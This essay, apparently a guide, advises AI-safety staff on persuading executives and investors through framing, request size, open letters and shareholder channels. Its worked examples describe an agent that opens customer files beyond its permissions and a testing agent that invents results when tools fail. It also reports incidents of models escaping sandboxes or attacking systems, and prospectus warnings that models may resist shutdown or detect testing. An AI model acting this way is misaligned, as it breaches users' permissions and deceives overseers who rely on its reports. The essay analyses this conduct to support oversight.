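The survey and experimental results favour moral language, while most of the people interviewed rely on business arguments. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mayer and colleagues started from the observation that employees believe economic language works best, so interviews in which staff express that belief are weak evidence against the survey and experimental results. And if most staff avoid moral arguments, they will have few examples of those arguments succeeding or failing.

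The interviewees have a better reply, which is that their requests require a bigger sacrifice. Guilt may well be enough to persuade a manager to sponsor a health programme but not to miss a launch. No study cited here compares moral and business arguments for a launch delay, so it's unclear which works better for the researcher's request.

Several frontier developers have said publicly that safety is part of their purpose, which sets them apart from most companies in the surveys. If moral arguments are effective because they fit a company's mission, they should work unusually well at these developers. However, the researcher needs to use the company's own words, which may not include "ethics".

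*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, such words appeared seven times, against 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 386 of "risk". Even among 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven mentioned ethics in the text. This suggests that an employee who calls the permissions problem "unsafe" is using the company's normal language, while one who calls it "unethical" may sound like an outside critic. However, OpenAI chose these texts for the public, so they don't show how its executives talk in meetings.

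One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that some coworkers cared deeply about AI safety and could be persuaded to care about fairness too, but only through arguments about safety and long-term benefit to people, not compliance. For an executive like this, the business framing might be less persuasive, even though it sounds more hard-headed.

A company's mission can be a reason to launch as well as a reason for caution. An executive may sincerely believe that the world is safer if the company stays ahead of less careful competitors, and a researcher can't easily win that argument in ten minutes. "Our mission is to benefit humanity" is compatible with almost any release date. A narrower promise, such as "the agent opens only what you permit", is harder to reinterpret because it is either true of the agent or not.

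Moral language can also sound like an accusation. The ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study who avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" had presumably learned this, and Ahlawat and colleagues heard of product teams who resented being told "what's right on our platform". If moral language works through anticipated guilt, timing should matter. An executive who hears it before a decision can avoid the guilt by acting, but one who hears it afterwards is being blamed, and the easiest escape is to decide that the researcher is exaggerating. So a duty framing is probably safest when the decision is still open and the researcher includes herself, as in "we would be breaking our promise".

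### One problem in four framings

The researcher could put the finding from her larger test to an executive in any of these ways.

| Framing | What she could say | The cheapest way to satisfy it | What may drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | "A customer whose records the agent opens may go to a journalist." | Lock the customer folder and prepare a statement | Folders that wouldn't interest a journalist |
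| Law | "Our contracts say that the agent stays within the customer's permissions." | Change the contracts | Access that breaks no contract |
| Revenue | "Large customers won't give the agent real work if it ignores their permissions." | Offer those customers extra controls | Small customers |
| Duty | "We tell customers that they decide what the agent may open. In these runs they didn't." | Stop telling them that | How much money and delay the fix is worth |

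In each row, the executive could take the easiest option and leave the agent unchanged, even under the duty framing. So before the meeting, the researcher can ask whether the executive could accept her reason without fixing the problem. If so, she needs to add a sentence explaining why the easiest option wouldn't fix it. For the legal framing, she might say "new contract terms wouldn't stop the agent from opening the records".

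The researcher doesn't have to use the same framing for everyone. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study had a "standard battery" of arguments but used them differently with data scientists and with people who managed model risk. The chief lawyer may need to hear about the contracts, and the head of product about the large customers. But these people talk to one another, and if one has heard about a contract problem and another about a lost sale, they may conclude that there are two small problems, or that the researcher says whatever suits her audience. Giving everyone the same one-page summary of the facts, including the rate and the suspected cause, would help prevent both conclusions.

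### A risk that nobody outside would see

The first three framings depend on an outsider who could notice the problem and penalize the company for it, but some risks have no such outsider. Suppose the company also uses the agent internally to run safety tests on its next model. In five of 10,000 tests, a tool failed and the agent filled in a plausible result instead of reporting the failure. A colleague spotted this by chance. No customer will see these tests, and no journalist is likely to hear of them.

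The reputational argument is now very weak. The researcher could warn that the story might leak, but the executive could respond by limiting who knows about the problem, which would make it harder to fix.

The legal argument depends on what the company has told others. If it has given a regulator or a customer test results and some of them were invented, its lawyers will want to know immediately. If the results have stayed inside the company, the lawyers may see nothing to act on.

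Revenue gives her a slightly stronger argument, since made-up results waste researchers' time and make an internal tool less useful. But five bad results in 10,000 waste almost no time, so an executive who thinks only about cost would rank the problem near the bottom. An estimate of lost working hours leaves out the danger that one of those five tests might have been the one in which the next model tried to escape from its sandbox.

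The remaining stakes are duty and the executive's own need for accurate information. The researcher could say, "We tell the public that we test our models before release, and the agent made up some of the results." Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews suggest that an issue like this usually stalls when there is no regulator, unhappy user or crisis behind it. Mayer and colleagues' results suggest that this sentence has a better chance than most moral appeals because it refers to something the company says about itself. She can also add that the executive will soon use these results to decide whether the next model is safe to release, which is a concern that doesn't depend on anyone outside the company.

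## Asking for a small step or a broad change

After giving the executive a reason to act, the researcher has to decide what to ask for. For the permissions problem, she could make an incremental request, a limited step that managers can grant without changing their main plans, such as having the agent alert the customer's administrator whenever it opens a folder outside its permissions. An engineer could add the alert in perhaps a week, but the agent would still open those folders. She could instead make a broad request, for a change of strategy, structure or pace, such as holding the release until engineers have retrained the agent to stop when a tool fails. Retraining would address the likely cause, but the company would miss its launch date.

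### The case for small steps

The best-known argument for incremental requests is Karl Weick's essay *Small Wins* (1984), which warned against describing social problems on a massive scale. He argued that people can't think through something so large, and that the anxiety it causes makes their thinking less flexible. He recommended pursuing small wins, which he defined as concrete, complete and implemented outcomes of moderate importance.

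In one of Weick's examples, a group within the American Library Association persuaded the Library of Congress to stop classifying books on gay liberation under abnormal sexual relations. The change was small, but it was complete and visible. Weick thought that a series of such wins attracts allies, deters opponents and lowers resistance to the next proposal. He also compared small wins to miniature experiments, because each attempt shows who will help and who will object. But he warned that they rarely follow an orderly sequence, since conditions change after each one. A researcher who gets her alert therefore can't count on getting the retraining next.

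Weick supported his argument with cases and existing psychology but did not test it. Trish Reay and colleagues provided field evidence in *Legitimizing a New Role* (2006), a study of how nurse practitioners became accepted in health care in Alberta, Canada. Supporters of the new role looked for openings, fitted it into existing routines and showed colleagues that it was useful. Each success made later ones easier, but the study does not show how often small wins stop after the first. The supporters also wanted to add something to the system, which is probably easier than delaying a product.

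Some staff at technology companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had introduced an ethics review that was optional at first, so they had to chase product teams to take part. Leaders later made it compulsory. Staff also tried out new methods on easy problems in less visible products, where a failure would do little damage. Wang and colleagues identified ease of implementation as one of six motives for companies to work on responsible AI.

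Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) gives another reason to be cautious about broad requests. Burris distinguished supportive suggestions, which aim to preserve or improve how an organisation already works, from challenging ones, which aim to change it. In a field study and two experiments, managers rated employees who made challenging suggestions as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. They tended to see these employees as less loyal and more threatening.

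Most incremental requests are supportive in this sense, but the size of a request doesn't determine whether it sounds like a challenge. The researcher could present a large request, such as a delay, as a way to protect the launch from a recall, or ask for something as small as the alert in a tone that implies the executive was careless. Burris compared kinds of suggestion rather than sizes, so his results are better evidence for how to word a request than for how much to ask for.

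### What small steps leave undone

Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had agreed with product teams to spread fixes over several releases instead of demanding all of them before the first. This at least schedules the work. But product teams typically planned two weeks to three months ahead and tended to postpone long projects repeatedly. The people who agreed to the fixes may also have moved to another team by the third release.

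Companies also favoured "band-aid" fixes that reduced the harm users saw without changing the model or its data. One interviewee, describing an emergency response to bad publicity, expected product teams to choose such fixes nine times out of ten when responsible AI staff weren't involved. These fixes can also cause unexpected problems. One company added a blocklist before public demonstrations of its new products, which broke other systems.

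The alert could easily become the permanent answer to the permissions problem. The executive could truthfully tell a worried customer that the company had acted, even though the agent was still opening folders. A small step is more useful if it makes the larger decision easier later. Suppose she asks for a test, before every release, of how the agent behaves when its tools fail. The test wouldn't stop any unauthorised actions, but it would regularly give managers a figure to help them decide whether to retrain. If she can get only one small step, she has to choose between the alert, which offers some protection now, and the test, which offers better evidence later.

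Asking for more can also win concessions. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about an ethics team that wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The ethics team might have got less if it had made only those recommendations, though the feature it was most worried about stayed in place.

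Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). People who read about an animal rights or climate movement supported its moderate faction more when the movement also had a faction that used radical tactics, such as property destruction. A radical agenda did not have this effect. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that a colleague's call for an end to all training, even if rejected, will make the researcher's request for a delay look modest. The participants were also members of the public judging activists, whereas an executive might respond to a radical colleague by trusting the whole safety team less.

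### The order of requests

In what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique, a small request comes before a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. About 17% agreed when this was the first request. Among those asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. The usual explanation is that people who grant the small request come to see themselves as people who help with such things.

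The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses, then follows it with a smaller one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years, and none agreed. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. 50% said yes, compared with about 17% of students who heard only the second request. In a follow-up, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the second request. This fits the explanation that people feel they should answer a concession with one of their own.

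Later meta-analyses found much smaller effects, with an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for each technique. A correlation of 0.1 is about the difference between 45% and 55% of people agreeing. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) reported that nearly half of the foot-in-the-door studies they reviewed found no effect or the opposite effect. But when Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the zoo experiment in Germany, they found rates of agreement similar to the original. A meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues (2012) found that door-in-the-face reliably increased the number of people who said yes, but not the number who then did what they had agreed to do.

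These results are about small favours between strangers. A householder who agrees to display a sign decides alone and gives up very little, while an executive who delays a launch has to justify it to other people and may damage their career. The executive also has time to think and will deal with the researcher again. Door-in-the-face works best when the second request follows immediately, but a company may take weeks to refuse a delay. An executive who has negotiated contracts will probably recognise an inflated opening demand, and the researcher will then have less credibility when she raises her next finding.

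She therefore shouldn't ask for a delay she doesn't want. If she does want one, she can say so: "I think we should hold the release. If you decide against that, we need at least the alert."

### A worked comparison

Suppose the alert would remove 10% of the risk from unauthorised actions and has a 60% chance of approval. Holding the release for retraining would remove 80% of the risk and has a 10% chance of approval. All figures in this example are invented.

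If the researcher asks for the retraining first, she has a 10% chance of removing 80% of the risk, an expected reduction of 8%. In the other 90% of cases she asks for the alert instead, which adds 90% × 60% × 10%, or 5.4%. The total expected reduction is 13.4%.

If she asks for the alert first, the result depends on how the answer changes her chance of getting the retraining later. Assume this chance is *p* if the alert is approved and falls to 5% if it is refused. The alert would remove 10% of the risk immediately, and the retraining would then remove a further 70%.

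| Plan | Calculation | Average share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 60% × 10% | 6% |
| Retraining only | 10% × 80% | 8% |
| Retraining first, alert as fallback | 8% + 5.4% | 13.4% |
| Alert first, retraining later | 60% × (10% + 70% × *p*) + 40% × 5% × 80% | 7.6% + 42% × *p* |

The last two rows are equal when *p* is about 14%, so starting small is better only if getting the alert raises the chance of getting the retraining from 10% to more than 14%. The required relative increase is about 38% whether the starting chance is 10% or 2%, as long as a no halves that chance.

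A foot-in-the-door effect with a correlation of 0.1, converted to odds, would raise a 10% chance to about 14%. Even if the laboratory effect applied fully to executives, the two plans would do almost equally well. The researcher therefore can't use the experiments to choose an order.

The answer depends more on three assumptions.

- Being refused the retraining doesn't affect her chance of getting the alert. If it annoys the executive enough to cut that chance from 60% to 30%, starting broad removes only 10.7% on average, and starting small is better whenever *p* is above about 7%.
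- Retraining does as much good later as it does now. If some of the harm happens while she waits, so that later retraining removes only 60% of the risk, *p* has to be above about 21%.
- The alert adds nothing once engineers have retrained the agent. If its benefit were additional, the threshold for *p* would fall to about 12%.

Burris's findings cast the most doubt on the first assumption. If the executive tends to treat broad requests as disloyal, the researcher may do better to start with a small one. She has more reason to start by asking for the delay if the launch is three weeks away and the executive is used to blunt disagreement.

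The comparison also leaves out the downsides of the retraining. An executive who thinks a delay would do more harm than the unauthorised actions won't be persuaded by the average amount of risk the retraining removes.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that made a small request about a very large change. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

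The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they didn't ask any company to slow down now.

The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026) copied it that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one early count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI company DeepMind. Senior staff were therefore overrepresented, and most employees did not sign even this mild request, although some may never have seen it.

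In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text and that count, the blogger thezvi attributes the level of support partly to the wording. The drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause" or "shutdown", and left out the full extent of the danger. This allowed people with very different views to sign. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

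Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, called the statement "softpedaling" and objected in particular to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models that sometimes escape and hack companies, while signatories meant something that could destroy humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but thinks it was the right choice, because a more explicit statement would have attracted fewer signatures. But if Soares is right about how people read it, an executive could endorse the statement without learning how worried many of the company's own staff are.

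The careful wording didn't prevent misunderstanding either. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, described the request as one for a slowdown, when it was for the option to slow down. Critics asked why the companies needed the government at all. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "They could just stop." On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival developers' public statements were full of doom.

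A broader demand had attracted many more signatories the year before. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that over 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. That is nearly twice the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation in the LinkedIn count. Because the two letters also differed in their signatories and timing, comparing them can't show that milder wording persuaded the companies. But OpenAI plausibly found it easier to endorse a request about what the world may need "at some point in the future".

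### Endorsement and changed conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the July letter. This committed them to very little, because the request was addressed to the government and concerned tools that didn't yet exist. The endorsements show that the issue had the companies' attention and that they were willing to be associated with it, but not that they acted on it.

Over the next three weeks, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its possible hacking capabilities. Anthropic, however, said that its most capable models didn't require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No one could have predicted this difference from the companies' endorsements of the letter alone.

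By September, both companies had taken steps to pause some training while they investigated incidents involving their models. Fortune (2026) attributes this partly to growing concern among staff, though the incidents themselves are an obvious alternative explanation. It adds that both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

That month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Employees at several companies then took the broad request directly to top executives, urging them to pause development until there were proper safeguards, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Two people who attended a staff meeting at OpenAI said that Sam Altman told employees the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

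Altman said yes, but on a condition that his employees couldn't meet themselves. The same report describes several obstacles to a joint pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, they feared that an agreement to slow down might break competition law, and Chinese companies might catch up. Wording the request better would not remove any of these obstacles. A useful follow-up question would have been what OpenAI would do if its rivals refused.

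One part of the problem that staff can address is that employees at each company may not know what employees elsewhere want. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that this earlier letter, about military AI, was meant partly to create "shared understanding" across rival companies. In September, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began helping workers collectively hold their companies to safety commitments. Such organising might make it harder for an executive to say that nobody else would slow down, but it can't make a rival's executives agree to slow down.

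OpenAI paused later that month without waiting for its rivals. But Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links the pause to a model's escape onto the internet, which explains it more directly than the staff's request does.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is a better example of a company acting without an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He said no security incident had prompted it. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

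Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In the same essay, he urged Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is at most about a quarter as long as the one he proposed for everyone. The shorter wait is consistent with the company's concern about competitors, and adopting it still goes further than only endorsing a legal requirement.

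It is unclear whether the six-week delay was a fallback that staff won by asking for much more. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Mills had reported less than a week earlier that some employees wanted to stop training new models entirely, and Amodei confirmed some of that reporting in his essay. But Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay to Mills, so his report can't have caused the delay. Pressure from staff since September might have contributed, along with worries about security or a new law, but nothing public shows which mattered most.

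People also disagree about whether a delay like this is a broad change. A product manager would probably think so. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in August that keeping humans in charge would take more than one company's temporary pause, and that governments needed to step in. The companies' calls for regulation had achieved little by the end of November. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

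The executive might give a similar reply to the researcher with the permissions log, saying that the company strongly supports an industry standard for agent permissions. That may be sincere, but it doesn't change the agent or the launch date. The researcher can ask what the company will do if no standard exists by the launch, and who has the authority to hold the release.

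## Bringing in investors

An executive who delays the release has to explain why, often to the company's investors, who fund it and may choose some of its directors. If a large investor asks how often the agent ignores its permissions, someone senior has to find out, even in a week when the researcher couldn't get ten minutes with them.

She shouldn't email her log to a shareholder, because that would probably breach her confidentiality agreement, and at a listed company it could expose her to insider-trading law if the shareholder then sold shares. She can more safely go through people who already deal with investors, such as directors, the finance chief or the lawyers who write the company's risk disclosures. US law also protects employees who report suspected securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator.

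### What investors can do at different companies

An investor with a board seat can put a subject on the agenda and ask the chief executive to respond. Investors can also make funding depend on a promise, for example by releasing half of an investment only after a security review. They need no formal power to ask questions privately. A shareholder proposal is a request that shareholders vote on at a company's annual meeting. In the US, most such proposals are advisory, so managers may legally ignore even a majority vote. Companies with disclosure duties must describe important risks to investors even if no one asks.

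| Channel | Private company | Newly listed company | Listed company that founders control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Large investors often negotiate them | Shareholders elect directors, and early investors may keep seats | Founders, or a body they set up, decide most elections |
| Funding conditions | Strong when the company needs its next round | Weak just after a listing, when it has plenty of cash | The same |
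| Private questions | Major investors can ask at any time | Large funds can ask, but executives can't give them important news before other investors | The same, though executives risk less by giving a poor answer |
| Shareholder proposals | Rare | Available, usually after a waiting period | Available, but founders can defeat them |
| Disclosure duties | Mostly set by contract, plus the law against fraud | A prospectus, then regular public reports | The same as at other listed companies |

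Anthropic belongs in both of the last two columns. It listed on 19 November 2026, and its seven founders control most shareholder votes. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2020, even someone with $25,000 of shares has to hold them for a year before submitting a proposal. If those rules still apply, people who first bought shares at the listing can't submit one until late 2027.

### OpenAI's adult mode

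In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, postponed it to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March. Most of what outsiders know comes from Financial Times reporting, which The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relays in detail. At least five things worked against the plan.

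The first was harm to users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the feature, and that one adviser warned of creating a "sexy suicide coach". The phrase vividly conveys how severe the harm could be, but not how often it might occur. OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

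The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age check took minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If both figures are right and testing resembled real use, the check could have taken about 12 million minors a week for adults. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general, which may also count adults taken for minors. OpenAI called its error rate normal for the industry, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

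Engineers had trouble building the feature. When they trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project served OpenAI's mission, and one senior employee left because of it.

Some investors objected on other grounds. Two people told the Financial Times that these investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Engadget adds that they were worried partly because xAI's rival model, Grok, had generated fake nude images of real people, including children.

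OpenAI was cutting back to its core products. In the same week, it closed its video generator, Sora, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. The company said it wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on productivity tools such as coding assistants, a plan investors also preferred.

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but that is its own interpretation. Isolating their effect would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without their objection, given that its advisers, engineers and staff favored the same decision, which also suited its product strategy. Investors may also have got their worries from staff or the lawsuits, in which case they were partly repeating someone else's argument.

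The order of events gives a little evidence about why the plan ended. The plan didn't end immediately when the advisers objected. But OpenAI had already postponed the launch twice, which suggests that the plan had other problems too.

The investors reportedly also weighed a small gain against a large risk to reputation. If adult mode had promised to double OpenAI's revenue, the same danger to minors might have bothered them less. So the researcher can draw only modest hope from this case of using investors to delay an important product, where the gain is much larger.

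### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors opposed the board. The directors had dismissed Altman on 17 November. Their only public explanation was that he "was not consistently candid" in his communications with them, and they gave no example.

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI when Altman was dismissed, so Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had neither a board seat nor a vote. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and within days it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave if the board didn't resign. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

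The directors' vague explanation gave investors nothing to weigh against an obvious threat to their money. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the board had said this at the start, some investors might have hesitated, though this is only a guess. Employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

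It's also unclear whether the dismissal was a safety decision. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in 2024 that it followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how investors respond to a specific safety warning. It is better evidence that investors can have a great deal of influence without any votes, though nobody can separate the effect of their pressure from the effect of the staff's.

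In both cases, the investors acted like people protecting the value of their stake. A researcher who wants their help should expect them to ask how her finding affects that value.

### Votes on AI proposals

Shareholders of large listed technology companies can raise AI risks more openly. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI and what they were doing about them. The proposal received about 21% of votes at Microsoft in December 2023, and about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in 2024.

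Founder control makes these figures hard to compare. Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling founder, so 21% is a fair measure of what its investors thought. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes that give him about 61% of the total. If he voted against the proposal and every other shareholder voted, the 17% it received was about 44% of the other shareholders' votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 51% of the votes at Alphabet, where the same calculation gives about 37%. Some outside shareholders don't vote, so support among those who did was probably higher at both companies.

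What a proposal asks for also matters. In December 2024, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft to report on how it obtains the data it uses for AI. That proposal got about 36% of the vote, perhaps because it dealt with privacy and copyright, where investors can more easily imagine a lawsuit. But the proposer and the year were different too.

All these votes took place before agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, so investors may now be more worried. None of the proposals asked a company to delay a model, which investors would probably find harder to support than a request for a report.

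At Anthropic, the split of votes is even less favourable to outsiders. The founders hold one special share through a separate company, and it always carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that this includes shareholder proposals. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported. They also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, so outsiders have less than 49.9% of the vote.

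The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have "zero voice". That is slightly too strong, because a shareholder proposal can embarrass managers without passing. If nearly all outside shareholders asked for better safety reporting, executives would notice, though they could still refuse.

### Whether pressure changes conduct

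Research in other industries suggests that shareholders can get companies to disclose more, but it is much less clear that shareholders can get companies to behave better. Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan (2021) found that large US companies facing environmental proposals from shareholders later disclosed more about their climate risks, particularly if the proposals came from long-term institutional investors.

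Parthiban David, Matt Bloom and Amy Hillman (2007) found that social performance, roughly how well companies treat workers, communities and the environment, got worse after shareholder proposals, even when managers had settled with the shareholders. They suggest that managers spent resources on resisting the pressure and that some settlements were symbolic. Companies that attract proposals may have been getting worse anyway, so the study doesn't prove that the proposals caused the decline.

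Private dialogue has a mixed record. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li (2015) studied 2,152 attempts by one large investor to change environmental, social or governance practices at US companies. About 18% succeeded, and those took about a year and a half on average, which is far too slow to affect a launch three weeks away.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2010 US law that required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public on a government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with others whose owners didn't have to report to the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

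This study is unusually relevant to framing because the facts stayed the same and only the document reporting them changed. It is also a study of real injuries rather than opinions. But a mine's injuries are easy to count and compare with those of other mines, and nobody has an equivalent count for models that might deceive their testers.

### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of an AI developer's prospectus is the closest thing to a safety record in its financial documents. Anthropic's prospectus is part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 pages to risk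 factors in its somewhat shorter prospectus.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It warned that models might resist being shut down, and might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a further warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which the company also said that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits what the tests can show.

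The prospectus mostly describes these dangers by their possible effects on the company. For example, Anthropic wrote that a serious accident with any developer's model could damage the industry's reputation and bring in regulation that "could adversely affect our business". The risk section of this legal document uses the business framing because its purpose is to tell investors how they might lose money.

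The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Public statements by staff support part of this complaint. Anthropic wrote in the filing that AI could be catastrophic "if not developed and deployed responsibly", which implies that a responsible developer can avoid the catastrophe. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as The State of AI reports. Investors would learn more from that second statement than from long warnings about what AI could do.

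### Attention or protection from lawsuits

A long list of warnings helps protect a company from lawsuits. Under US law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, while its directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. Everyone involved therefore has a reason to mention anything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

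But the same liability can make lawyers ask questions they otherwise wouldn't. Google discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, might have exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts. Its legal staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. Alphabet, its parent company, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 an appeals court allowed important parts of the case to go ahead. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

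A company can therefore get into trouble for warning that something "could" happen when it already has. This gives the researcher a way to reach people who might otherwise ignore her. If the prospectus warns that agents could exceed their permissions, she can ask the lawyers whether they know about the three cases in her log. They may decide that three harmless test results are too minor to disclose, but someone with access to the chief executive will at least have read about them.

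She could ask them the same about the agent's invented test results, which might make the company's statements to investors about its testing misleading.

One reason to doubt that the warnings do much beyond this is that they are so general. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) found that markets react more strongly to specific risk factors than to vague ones, and that specific ones help analysts assess a company's risk. Investors would learn more from "Our agents took three unauthorised actions in 40,000 tests" than from another sentence beginning with "our models may".

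Investors also bought the shares eagerly. Anthropic sold them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they ended the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It's hard to see strong demand for caution in these prices, but the warnings may still have had an effect, because investors had known about Anthropic's views for years and might have paid even more without the risks. The public accounts also don't show whether writing the risk section changed any test or release at Anthropic, so we can't tell whether it directed managers' attention.

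### Harms that investors don't pay for

Investors can turn a safety problem into a financial one, but only to the extent that they bear the harm. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its listing. The other figures in this example are invented. If the company has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $200 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is at most 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. A delay that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $100 billion of expected damage but save the shareholders at most $7.5 billion. They would lose money if the delay cost the company more than that.

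Extinction would affect prices even less. thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds perform identically. If the chance of this is *p*, every investment's expected payoff is multiplied by 1 − *p*, so the risk doesn't change which investment looks better. A single investor's purchase also barely changes *p*.

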